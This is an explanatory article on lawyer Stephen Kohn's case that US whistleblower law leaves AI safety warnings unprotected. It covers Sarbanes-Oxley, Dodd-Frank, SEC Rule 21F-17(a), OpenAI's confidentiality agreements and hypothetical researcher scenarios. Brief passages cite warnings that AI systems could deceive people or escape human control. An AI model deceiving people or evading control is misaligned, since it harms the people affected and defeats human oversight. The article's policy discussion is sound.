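# Stephen Kohn on gaps in US whistleblower law for AI safety warnings

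## Who is Stephen Kohn, and what does he say is missing from the law?

Stephen M. Kohn is a Washington lawyer who represents whistleblowers, insiders who report wrongdoing or danger within their organisation or to an authority. In 2024 he represented anonymous whistleblowers from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, in a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of investments and of what companies tell investors. Around the same time he began to argue publicly that American whistleblower law is poorly suited to the AI industry. Congress has passed whistleblower protections sector by sector, but none specifically for AI. A worker who is fired for warning that a system is dangerous often has no federal protection if the company has broken none of the laws named in those statutes. Kohn also holds that the confidentiality agreements AI companies have used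 discourage even legally protected reports.

### Kohn's career and his stake in the question

Kohn earned his law degree in 1984 and is a founding partner of Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a firm that specialises in whistleblower cases. In 1988 he helped found an advocacy group, the National Whistleblower Center, and he chairs its board without pay. According to the Center's short biography, *Stephen M. Kohn*, he also helped draft two of the laws that matter most to AI workers, so he is criticising gaps in a body of law he helped write. One of the two is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects workers, mainly at publicly traded companies, who report fraud or breaches of SEC rules. The other is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which created the SEC's whistleblower awards and protects people who report securities violations to the SEC.

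Kohn's best-known victory was for Bradley Birkenfeld, a former UBS banker who helped the US authorities expose the Swiss bank's part in tax evasion by Americans. In 2009 UBS agreed to pay $780 million and turn over the names of thousands of account holders. Birkenfeld served 31 months in prison for withholding information about a client. In September 2012 the Internal Revenue Service paid him $104 million, then the largest award any individual whistleblower had received. A Washington Post profile, *Stephen Kohn wins another whistleblower case, this one for Bradley Birkenfeld* (Farhi, 2012), reported that Kohn had negotiated with the agency for three years and that his firm had worked for a share of the award. Kohn would not say how large the share was, only that it was not a standard one. Lawyers who work for a share in ordinary civil cases take between a quarter and a third, which would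 be $26 million to $35 million of Birkenfeld's award.

Kohn's firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, makes its money from whistleblower cases. According to *Stephen M. Kohn*, the firm's own profile of him, he has won clients more than $125 million in SEC awards. New whistleblower laws would bring such a firm new clients. That is a reason to discount his more sweeping remarks, though not necessarily by much, because anyone can check most of what he says against the statutes. The federal AI bill he supports also contains no award programme, although an employer who lost a case under it would have to pay the whistleblower's legal fees.

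Kohn's other main area of practice is contracts that silence workers. His firm says it has fought them since 1988, and that in 2015 it brought the first successful SEC case against a restrictive non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that bars someone from revealing specified information. The first such success before the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, came in 2024. Kohn therefore already had a legal theory to apply to OpenAI's agreements when they became news that year.

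### What a whistleblower law can do

The oldest function of whistleblower law is to forbid retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion, threats or other punishment for making a report. Lawyers call a report that qualifies for this protection a protected disclosure. The Anti-Money Laundering Act, one of dozens of statutes reproduced in the Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* (2026), is a typical modern example. An employer covered by the act may not "discharge, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist, harass" or otherwise discriminate against a worker for a covered report. A worker who suffers retaliation can complain to the Secretary of Labor, and if there is no final decision within 180 days, she can generally sue in federal court. She does not have to be right about the underlying violation. The federal antitrust statute, for instance, protects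 a report of anything the worker "reasonably believes" to be a breach of the antitrust laws. But these protections apply only if a statute covers the subject of the report.

Some laws also pay whistleblowers. Under Dodd-Frank, the SEC gives them between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases where the sanctions exceed $1 million. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who identified key witnesses, helped draft subpoenas and saved staff a great deal of time, but received nothing because the agency had not yet collected any money. Awards are also rare. That year the SEC received about 27,000 tips (some 12,000 of them from two people), awarded more than $60 million to 48 individuals and turned down 275. A programme of this kind cannot reward someone who reports a danger that breaks no law, because there is no sanction to share.

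Finally, a law can override a contract. The SEC's Rule 21F-17(a) forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC, so an NDA that blocks such a report breaches the rule. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Blowing the Whistle as an AI Employee*, a page of advice for potential clients, therefore tells AI workers that they may go to the SEC whatever they have signed. The rule covers only reports to the SEC about securities, so it does not free a worker to tell a newspaper or the public that a model is unsafe.

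### Some sixty laws, and none for AI

Kohn told TechTarget in June 2024 that there were about 60 federal whistleblower laws, on subjects including meat safety, the environment, securities, tax evasion and airline safety (*Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws*). An earlier Congressional Research Service survey, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Survey of Federal Whistleblower Laws, and More from CRS*, covered forty laws, eleven of them enacted after 1999. The total depends largely on which laws are included. The 2026 compilation, for example, includes the retaliation clauses of the age and disability discrimination acts but leaves out laws that grant a right without a way to enforce it. Kohn's argument does not depend on the exact number.

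Individual whistleblower laws can be narrow. Two federal statutes, for example, protect people who speak up about asbestos in schools. The 1980 act covers employees of state and local education agencies who bring an asbestos problem to public attention. The later Asbestos Hazard Emergency Response Act covers anyone who tells any other person about a potential violation of it, and gives a worker 90 days to seek review. Procedures also vary. *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, a guide from the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, which advises members of Congress, lists filing deadlines ranging from 30 days to three years. Some laws offer a jury trial, and others only an administrative hearing. One law for intelligence staff prohibits retaliation but provides no means of relief.

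The law is a patchwork because Congress usually added whistleblower protection when it was already regulating an industry or responding to a scandal. In the National Law Review's *An AI Whistleblower Bill is Urgently Needed* (2025), Sophie Luskin, a colleague of Kohn's at the firm, lists protections covering nuclear energy in 1978, federal employees in 1989, airlines in 2000, and Wall Street in 2010. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* links Sarbanes-Oxley to the collapse of the energy company Enron and Dodd-Frank to the 2008 financial crisis, and urges lawmakers to act before a comparable AI disaster.

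Technology never went through that process. Hannah Bloch-Wehba, a law professor at Texas A&M University, said in Bloomberg Tax's *AI Workers Seek Whistleblower Cover to Expose Emerging Threats* (2024) that the United States has no general law regulating tech, and that any existing whistleblower protections are part of other regulations. On her account, tech lacks a whistleblower statute because it lacks general regulation. The House office, which does not seek clients, agrees that tech workers have no dedicated statute and says they must rely on laws such as Sarbanes-Oxley or the Occupational Safety and Health Act where those apply.

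### The "Right to Warn" letter

AI workers had reached a similar conclusion. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of 4 June, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) explained why insiders at the leading AI companies needed protection and did not have it. Eleven current or former employees of OpenAI signed the letter, as did two from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Six of the thirteen signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

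The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal that outsiders do not about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how serious the risks are. In their view, the companies have only weak obligations to share this with governments, none to share it with the public, and a financial incentive to avoid oversight. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account, but broad confidentiality agreements stop employees from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves. Ordinary whistleblower protections, the signatories wrote, "focus on illegal activity", and no regulation yet covered many of the dangers they feared, up to and including the loss of control of AI systems.

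That last point is true of most US law, but the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act of 2009, the economic stimulus law, is an exception. It protected workers at organisations that received stimulus money if they reported "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" connected with those funds. The act listed such dangers separately from violations of law, so Congress has protected warnings about lawful dangers before.

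In the letter, Hilton and colleagues asked the companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risk, to set up an anonymous channel for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support a culture of open criticism as long as trade secrets were protected. They also asked the companies to promise not to punish people who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. Where no adequate channel existed, they wanted employees to be free to go public immediately. A company could promise all of this without any change in the law, and could in principle withdraw the promise later. OpenAI replied that it supported government regulation of AI and that its staff already had an anonymous hotline.

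The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, not Kohn, represented this group free of charge, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers. Kohn represented the anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers whose SEC complaint became public the following month.

### Kohn's argument

Kohn's first comment on the federal gap appeared in the same week as the letter. He told TechTarget there was no reason why an AI whistleblower "should have to look at other laws to gain protection". Taken literally, this is a complaint about having to search other laws, and it leaves open that those laws may provide protection. In the same interview, Kohn pointed to a state-court doctrine that he thought should cover a valid warning of catastrophe.

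By November, Kohn was blunter, telling Bloomberg Tax that "the vast majority of issues" raised by a developing technology "will not be covered". Bloomberg Tax also reported his view that Congress must act because courts will be reluctant to do so where lawmakers have not. Kohn did not list the issues he meant, so "vast majority" is best read as a practitioner's estimate. His two interviews are also slightly in tension, because if courts wait for Congress to act, a worker has less reason to trust a doctrine that state courts apply case by case.

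His later statements press for action but add little to the legal reasoning. In May 2025, he called on Congress to pass the new bill immediately in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Bipartisan AI Whistleblower Bill Introduced in Congress*, but the bill was still pending a year later. In *The Future of AI Regulation*, a 2026 article for the National Whistleblower Center, Smulison quoted Kohn's words from 2025 and explained the gap by comparing AI workers with nuclear energy and aviation workers, who have clear statutory protection.

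Three separate claims run through this debate, and each needs its own test.

Kohn's central claim is that federal law protects reports on listed subjects, and most of the dangers of AI are not on the list. Geoffrey Rapp, a law professor at the University of Toledo, told TechTarget that if a company lies to investors about the risks of its AI, a worker who reports the lie may have protection under Dodd-Frank, while a worker who reports the risk itself may have none. Frances Haugen reported Facebook to the SEC for misleading investors, though she was alarmed by hate speech, misinformation and harm to children. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told a Senate subcommittee that few people want to stake a career on a guess that their safety worry is financial enough for the SEC.

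Rapp makes the point about securities fraud, but Kohn's firm gives much the same advice. Its page for AI employees lists a mismatch between a company's public statements and its internal reality as something to report to the SEC. It also lists "underlying safety concerns", which on Rapp's reading would qualify only with some link to investors. The firm has been less careful when campaigning. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* states that OpenAI whistleblowers have "no explicit legal federal protections whatsoever", but the same page describes cases in which Dodd-Frank would help them. The two statements are consistent only if "explicit" means "written for AI".

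Dana Gold of the Government Accountability Project, another whistleblower group, told TechTarget that tech workers at privately held companies such as OpenAI are "very vulnerable legally". Kohn's firm is more hopeful about the SEC's rules. It advises that the SEC programme may cover a private company that has filed a Form D, the notice a business sends the SEC when it sells securities under an exemption from registration. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* likewise describes the rules that the firm invoked against OpenAI as covering both companies on the New York Stock Exchange and privately held ones. Kohn's complaint depends on that reading, since OpenAI was privately held. Sarbanes-Oxley, however, applies mainly to public companies, so how much of a gap remains depends on which law a worker needs.

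Kohn has spoken at most length about the chilling effect of contracts. In *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, issued in July 2024, he called OpenAI's agreements clear violations of Dodd-Frank and asked the SEC to investigate both the contracts and any misconduct that employees "may have been intimidated from disclosing". He argued that the government could not police the technology without information from insiders, and that the result might be a catastrophe. This problem is separate from the subject gap because it concerns reports that the law already protects. A new statute on AI dangers would not by itself solve it if workers still believed their contracts barred them from reporting. The statutes also cannot be used to determine how many workers stayed silent.

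OpenAI told Bloomberg Tax that in May 2024 it voided its non-disparagement clauses, which forbid people to criticise the company, and that its policy protects the right to raise issues with any government agency. Kohn's firm replies that the fear remains even though the clauses are gone. The best evidence on its page comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the letter's signatories, who left OpenAI in 2024. He recalled that, apart from the money and the risk of retaliation, he and his wife had badly wanted to know whether they were "actually legally in the clear".

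## Which AI safety warnings do federal laws protect now?

For someone in Kokotajlo's position, federal law has no single answer. Protection depends on who the employer is, what the report is about and who receives it. An invented case shows how much these details matter. A researcher at a privately held AI lab, one whose shares do not trade on a public exchange, finds that a new model gives users practical help in making a dangerous pathogen. The lab releases the model anyway, she speaks up, and the lab fires her. Her legal position differs across four versions of the story:

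- Variant A: She tells only her manager.
- Variant B: She tells the SEC that the lab misled its investors about the risk.
- Variant C: She warns a federal agency about the danger. The lab has broken no law.
- Variant D: She tells only her manager, as in Variant A, but she has evidence that the lab misled investors, and the lab's shares trade publicly.

### Sarbanes-Oxley

The whistleblower section of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 18 U.S.C. 1514A, applies to companies that have registered a class of securities with the SEC, as companies on a stock exchange must, and companies that have to file regular reports with it. It also applies to any subsidiary whose results appear in such a company's consolidated accounts, to the company's contractors, subcontractors and agents, and to credit rating organisations. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the part of the Labor Department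 that receives complaints under the act, reproduces the text in *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*. A researcher at a private lab that does contract work for a listed company might be able to argue that the section covers her. Otherwise, it does not cover privately held labs.

The report must also concern a violation the act covers: mail fraud, wire fraud, bank fraud, securities fraud, a breach of any SEC rule or a breach of any federal law against defrauding shareholders. Danger to the public is not on this list. As under the antitrust statute, a reasonable belief that a covered violation occurred is enough. Even if she has strong evidence that a model could help someone make a pathogen, her report does not meet the test unless she also reasonably believes that someone has committed fraud or broken an SEC rule.

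She may take her report to a federal regulatory or law enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, her supervisor, or anyone else at the company with authority to investigate misconduct. The list does not include newspapers. Luskin recalls in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that in 2024 employees told the press that OpenAI had rushed the testing of its GPT-4o model. Sarbanes-Oxley would not have protected them for that even if OpenAI had been a public company.

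The researcher who tells only her manager at the private lab (Variant A) has therefore chosen a permitted recipient, but the act covers neither her employer nor the subject of her warning. In a similar real dispute, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she opposed a risky launch and warned about child safety, according to Tech Policy Press. The company denied any link and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. But if she had raised her concerns only internally, she could not have tested the company's explanation in a Sarbanes-Oxley case, because OpenAI was private.

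At a publicly traded lab, the researcher with evidence that investors were misled (Variant D) has a claim. Two whistleblower lawyers, Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg, write in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) that the act may protect employees of public companies with AI products if the disclosure implicates securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of SEC rules. If the researcher's memo to her manager describes only the danger, the lab can argue that she reported a safety problem and not a covered violation. Her position would be much stronger if she compared the test results with what the lab had told investors.

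She then has 180 days from the retaliation, or from when she learned of it, to complain to the Labor Department. If the department has not reached a final decision after another 180 days, she can sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The burden of proof, which Congress borrowed from the airline whistleblower statute, favours her. She has to show that her report contributed to the dismissal, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. If she wins, she can get her job back, with back pay, interest and legal costs. She cannot sign these rights away in advance, and an employment contract cannot force her into private arbitration.

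### Dodd-Frank and *Digital Realty v. Somers*

The Dodd-Frank Act covers more employers but fewer workers. Its ban on retaliation (15 U.S.C. 78u-6(h)) begins "No employer may" and does not require the employer to be a public company. But it protects only a "whistleblower", which the act defines as someone who gives the SEC information relating to a securities law violation in the manner the SEC's rules require.

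For several years, courts disagreed about whether a worker who reported only to her own company could qualify. Under a 2011 SEC rule, she could. Paul Somers's case settled the question. Somers was a vice president at Digital Realty Trust, a California real estate company, from 2010 to 2014. The company fired him after he reported suspected securities violations to management but not to the SEC. Two lower courts sided with him, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers (2018)*.

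In February 2018 the Supreme Court ruled against him, 9–0. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018) explains that the Court limited the act's protection to people who report to the SEC. The ruling also invalidated the SEC's 2011 rule, as Covington's *In Digital Realty, the Supreme Court Hands the SEC a Big Loss* (2018) notes. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who wrote the opinion, found the statute's text plain, although she accepted that this reading "undoubtedly shields fewer individuals from retaliation" than the alternative (quoted in Insurance Journal's *Supreme Court, 9-0, Denies Bid to Expand Whistleblower Protections*, 2018).

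About 85% of those who had received SEC whistleblower awards by the time of the ruling first raised their concerns inside the company, according to the National Law Review. Under the ruling, Dodd-Frank would not have protected them until they went to the SEC.

The researcher at the publicly traded lab who told only her manager (Variant D) can, like Somers, sue under Sarbanes-Oxley but not under Dodd-Frank. She therefore loses Dodd-Frank's double back pay, its deadline of at least three years to sue and the right to go straight to federal court. If she had also sent her evidence to the SEC before the lab acted against her, she could have used both laws. Dodd-Frank would then have covered her report to her manager too, because it protects SEC whistleblowers for disclosures that Sarbanes-Oxley protects.

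Dodd-Frank also protects the researcher who tells the SEC that a private lab misled investors (Variant B). If the lab said during a funding round that the model had passed its biosecurity tests when it had failed them, her report would relate to a possible securities violation, and the lab could not lawfully fire her for making it.

She would still have to prove that the lab fired her because of her report to the SEC. With some exceptions, the SEC may not release information that could reasonably be expected to reveal a whistleblower's identity, and a lawyer can file a report for an anonymous client. An employer is less likely to punish someone it cannot identify, but if the lab did not know about her report, she would struggle to show that the report led to her firing. If the lab fired her because she had complained to her manager about the pathogen risk, Dodd-Frank might not help her. Her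 contract could also require her to take the case to arbitration, because Dodd-Frank's section on SEC whistleblowers does not ban forced arbitration as Sarbanes-Oxley does.

### Private companies and Form D

Kohn's firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, advises AI workers that the SEC's programme may cover a private company if it has filed a Form D. Luskin, who used to work there, describes Dodd-Frank's reach more narrowly, saying AI workers can seek its protection when "a publicly traded company or company registered with the SEC" breaks the securities laws. Companies file a Form D to claim an exemption from registration, so filing one does not count as registering.

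The statute supports the firm's broader view. Neither its definition of a whistleblower nor its ban on retaliation mentions public companies, and federal securities law prohibits fraud in sales of both private and public shares. The form is useful mainly as evidence that the company has sold securities to investors. Being private does not by itself exempt a lab that has raised money this way from the SEC's authority.

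The firm writes less carefully about safety. Its page for AI employees says they may report to the SEC, among other things, safety concerns that might interest any federal agency. This is reasonable as advice on what someone can report, because anyone can send information to the SEC. The agency can then share what a whistleblower gives it with the Attorney General and other regulators where that serves the securities laws and protects investors.

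Protection against retaliation is a separate matter. If the researcher sent the SEC only her test results, without connecting them to investors, the lab could argue that she had not reported a securities violation and so was not a whistleblower under the act. A worried employee could easily take the page's statement that AI whistleblowers "are protected" to cover every item on the list.

Where there is a link to investors, the worker's protection does not depend on the SEC bringing a case, and the agency has brought few. Debevoise, a law firm that advises companies, counted only one AI-related fraud case under the SEC's current leadership as of March 2026 in *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026). It also noted that the agency had set up a unit to target fraud involving new technologies, and that its examiners were checking the accuracy of companies' statements about AI. A researcher could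 therefore have a good retaliation claim over a report that the SEC never acts on.

### Turning a safety concern into a securities complaint

Frances Haugen's case shows how a safety concern can become a securities complaint. US law had no general whistleblower protection for warnings about hate speech or harm to children, so she complained that Facebook had misled investors, which let her use the SEC's whistleblower protections, according to Bloomberg Tax. Facebook was a public company, and she could compare its public statements with what she had learned inside it. Kohn's firm recommends that AI workers make the same comparison.

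The approach has a drawback, because the SEC judges whether a company misled investors, and a product can be dangerous even if no investor was misled. A lab that disclosed a serious danger to its investors would be harder to report than one that lied about a smaller danger.

At a Senate hearing in September 2024, Helen Toner described how potential whistleblowers have to guess whether a safety worry is financial enough for the SEC. This is hard to judge because a safety researcher knows what her tests found, but may never have seen what the lab told its investors and may not know whether they would care. The reasonable belief test gives her some room for error, but she might not learn whether a court considers her belief reasonable until after she has lost her job. Margaret Mitchell, a former Google research scientist who also appeared at the hearing, said that for anyone considering whistleblowing,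 "it's you and you alone" against a rich company and its lawyers.

### Warnings about lawful dangers

The researcher has the weakest claim when she warns a federal agency about a danger but the lab has broken no law (Variant C). Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports to federal agencies only if they concern covered violations, and it does not bind her privately held employer. Dodd-Frank protects her only if she reports a securities violation to the SEC. The seriousness of the danger makes no difference under either law. This situation most worried the signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter, and Kohn is right that federal law leaves a gap here.

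The False Claims Act, another federal law, might help her if the government had bought the model. It allows private individuals to sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it. Luskin reports that whistleblower tips accounted for about 70% of the civil fraud money the government recovered between 1987 and 2023, or nearly $53 billion. The act also protects workers who try to stop such fraud, at private companies as well as public ones, and it can protect a worker who has complained only to her employer. If the lab had sold the model to a federal agency after falsely certifying that it had passed required safety tests, the researcher could have a claim even in Variant A. But the act requires a false claim for government money, and the lab in Variant C has made none.

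The nuclear and airline statutes come closer to what AI workers want because they deal with safety directly. The Energy Reorganization Act protects nuclear workers who report suspected breaches of the nuclear energy laws to their employers. The airline law, known as AIR21, protects airline workers who report suspected breaches of federal aviation safety rules to their employers or the government. Neither law requires workers to show that anyone deceived investors, and both apply whether or not the company is publicly traded.

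However, these laws work well largely because both industries already have detailed safety rules. A mechanic who thinks an aircraft is unsafe can usually point to a standard that the airline has broken, but a researcher who thinks an AI model is unsafe often cannot, because Congress has not passed comparable standards for AI models. If Congress copied the airline law and replaced "air carrier safety" with "AI safety", the researcher in Variant C would still have no violation to report. To protect her, Congress would have to either write the safety rules as well or protect warnings about danger even when no law has been broken, as it did for projects funded by the 2009 stimulus.

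### What the labs' public offerings changed

Sarbanes-Oxley covers many more AI workers now than when the "Right to Warn" letter appeared, because several leading AI labs now belong to public companies. The SEC declared Anthropic's registration statement effective on 18 November 2026, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq the next day, as Anthropic (2026) announced. Anthropic's staff can now bring claims under the act, but on its plain wording the act would not cover retaliation that happened before the company became subject to it.

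An AI lab does not need its own stock listing for Sarbanes-Oxley to cover its US staff, because the act extends to subsidiaries whose results appear in a listed parent's consolidated accounts. Google DeepMind was already part of a listed company, Alphabet. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, merged with the rocket company SpaceX in early 2026 and later took the name SpaceXAI (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). SpaceX went public in June, raising $75 billion (Ruwitch, 2026, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*).

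OpenAI remains private. It submitted confidential paperwork for an offering in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), but a confidential draft does not bring a company under Sarbanes-Oxley. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing that year, telling Fortune that going public would be ill-advised "given everything happening with safety" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). At the end of November the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, still expected the offering in 2027. Altman's decision may give OpenAI more freedom to put safety ahead of its shareholders, but it also postpones Sarbanes-Oxley protection for employees who report fraud to their managers. Until then, OpenAI staff who want federal protection for reporting a securities violation generally have to go to the SEC.

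A listing also gives workers more company statements to check against internal evidence. Anthropic's registration statement contains more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including a warning about "existential risks to humanity", according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. If a public company tells investors that its models passed a safety test and an employee knows they failed it, she has a plausible securities complaint. But broad warnings can make such complaints harder to bring. A company that has told investors its technology might threaten humanity can argue that it did not mislead them about danger in general. The employee would then need to identify a more specific falsehood, or a known problem that the company had presented as hypothetical.

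Even at a publicly traded company, Sarbanes-Oxley does not protect warnings made to the press or the public. In September 2026, Ma reported, an Anthropic researcher publicly announced his resignation and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of acting irresponsibly. Sarbanes-Oxley would not stop Anthropic, whose shares now trade on the Nasdaq, from firing a current employee who made the same accusation in a newspaper interview. It also would not protect her if she reported a danger to a federal agency but the company had fully disclosed that danger to investors and it broke no law.

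## How can confidentiality agreements silence workers whom the law protects?

A worker with a legal right to report may stay silent because a contract she signed appears to forbid it. In Variant B, a researcher wants to tell the SEC that her private lab misled investors. Dodd-Frank protects her from retaliation, and the lab cannot lawfully use an NDA to stop her. But suppose her employment agreement bars her from disclosing confidential information without the company's written consent and mentions no exceptions. Without legal training, she may not know that this clause can't lawfully stop her from going to the SEC. If she believes what the contract says, she won't report, and the lab will never have to defend the clause in court.

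Lawyers call this a chilling effect. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined it in *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026). It interviewed officials at four agencies and specialists at six organisations that help whistleblowers or advise employers. Most of the specialists said that unclear or overly restrictive NDAs discourage reports. They explained that courts will probably not enforce a very broad NDA, but employees may not know that. Some also said that a worker may have to pay a lawyer just to find out what her NDA allows, and pay again to defend herself if the company sues her, even if she is right. These are practitioners' judgements, and GAO did not estimate how many reports NDAs deter.

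### Kokotajlo's equity

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on forecasting at OpenAI for two years and announced his resignation in April 2024. OpenAI was then asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign or broke the terms risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and news outlets valued it at $1.7 million to $2 million.

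The news site Vox published the terms on 17 May. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours, and the next day Altman promised that the company would not cancel any former employee's vested equity. Kokotajlo was still not entirely free to speak, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still applied.

His case shows how much financial pressure a lab can put on a departing employee, but he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI in public rather than make a protected disclosure. The SEC's rule would not have overridden the contract for that. The same clause could also have deterred protected reports. It barred disparaging statements "to any third party", according to the wording reproduced in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online forum post, and a worker could easily conclude that this included regulators.

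AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed such agreements, but it is unknown how many of them had anything to report. Equity also gives AI labs leverage over staff after they leave. Tech Policy Press points out that employees of private labs can often sell their shares only in sales the company organises, so a former employee may depend on the company's goodwill for years.

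### What Rule 21F-17(a) forbids

Rule 21F-17(a) prohibits any act that impedes a report to the SEC about a possible securities violation. A company can breach it by enforcing a confidentiality agreement against such a report, or even by threatening to enforce one.

The SEC also treats the wording of a contract as a breach in itself. In September 2024 it charged seven public companies in one week, mainly over clauses that made workers give up any whistleblower award. The companies paid between $19,500 and $1.39 million each. According to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC's Latest Enforcement Sweep*, the SEC made no finding that any of them had enforced the clauses or that any employee had kept quiet because of them. This approach suits the problem, because requiring proof that a clause had silenced someone would force the SEC to find workers who had not come forward.

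The SEC brought its first case of this kind in April 2015, against the engineering contractor KBR, which had made employees sign a confidentiality statement. Kohn's firm says it brought the case to the agency. To settle, KBR agreed to contact US employees who had signed since August 2011 and tell them that they did not need permission from its general counsel to speak to a government agency. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan's securities business paid $18 million, which GAO lists as the largest penalty the SEC has imposed for impeding whistleblowers. Its agreements had made clients keep quiet about the facts of disputes over their accounts, so the rule also protects people who are not employees.

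The SEC's case against Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company in Nebraska, is the best test of whether the rule reaches private companies such as OpenAI. Monolith's separation agreements expressly allowed former employees to file claims with government agencies but made them waive any award for doing so, as Davis Polk's *SEC files two more actions alleging employee severance agreements violated* explains. Only 22 former employees had signed, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Sanctions Privately Held Company for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule*. The SEC still treated the waiver as a breach, and Monolith paid $225,000 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2023) warned in announcing the settlement that "both private and public companies" must not discourage employees from contacting its staff.

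Kohn's firm was therefore right that the rule can apply to a private company, at least as the SEC reads it. Monolith settled, so no court ruled on that reading in its case.

### The complaint against OpenAI

Kohn's clients filed their complaint with the SEC in June 2024. On 1 July he sent Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, a seven-page letter urging the agency to investigate. The Washington Post obtained the letter from the office of Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa and a long-standing advocate of whistleblower protection, and made it public in *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024).

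Kohn alleged four violations, which Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) also lists. For each, his letter cited earlier SEC cases:

| Kohn's allegation | SEC cases he cited |
|---|---|
| Non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC | Brink's (2022) |
| Employees needed OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities | KBR (2015), BlueLinx (2016), Guggenheim Securities (2021), Brink's (2022) |
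| Employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, although the agreements contained securities violations | J.P. Morgan (2024) |
| Employees had to give up whistleblower awards | BlueLinx (2016), Health Net (2016), BlackRock (2017), HomeStreet (2017), Gaia (2023) |

The contracts Kohn sent to the SEC are confidential, so outsiders cannot check all these allegations against them. If OpenAI's agreements did waive awards, he had a strong case on that point, because the SEC had repeatedly penalised companies for such waivers. Monolith would have strengthened that case, but Kohn did not cite it as a precedent on awards. His argument about keeping the agreements secret had less support, because he cited only J.P. Morgan, whose agreements were with clients.

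Kohn asked the SEC to make OpenAI hand over every contract with an NDA, including its agreements with investors. He also wanted the company to tell all past and current employees about the violations and their right to report to the SEC. He argued that the SEC should fine OpenAI for each improper agreement and direct it to correct the culture of secrecy the agreements had created.

Notifying employees would do most to reduce the chilling effect, because it would correct the false belief that keeps people quiet. The fines would punish OpenAI and warn other labs. Kohn's clients might qualify for an award if the penalties exceeded $1 million.

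Kohn expected OpenAI to say that it had already fixed the problem. He countered that the SEC had sanctioned KBR even though the company agreed to change its wording, and that other AI companies needed to see the rule enforced.

### An investor protection rule as a channel for safety concerns

The strategy was clever because the contracts were the alleged violation, so Kohn did not have to show that OpenAI's models were dangerous or that the company had deceived investors. If he won, every OpenAI employee would learn that they could contact a federal agency without permission. According to Whistleblower Network News, Kohn considers an anonymous complaint to the SEC or the Commodity Futures Trading Commission the safest way to report an AI safety concern.

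Kohn's underlying concern was safety. In his July 2024 statement, he quoted OpenAI's acknowledgement that AI might pose "existential" risks and Google DeepMind's warning that future systems could develop weapons or deceive people. These risks are good reasons to want insiders to speak, but none of them is in itself a securities violation.

The strategy does not work when a safety warning has no connection to securities. Suppose the researcher whose lab has broken no law (Variant C) has signed an NDA that forbids her from giving her pathogen test results to a health agency. Blocking that report does not breach Rule 21F-17(a), because the report is neither to the SEC nor about securities.

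GAO found that, of the four agencies it studied, only the SEC takes action against restrictive NDAs themselves. The Federal Trade Commission has warned companies that it considers clauses that impede its investigations unenforceable. OSHA refuses to approve settlements that stop workers from reporting to the government, but it does not act directly against an NDA unless an employer uses it to retaliate. Even the SEC can only penalise the company and seek court orders about its future conduct, and cannot give a worker her job back.

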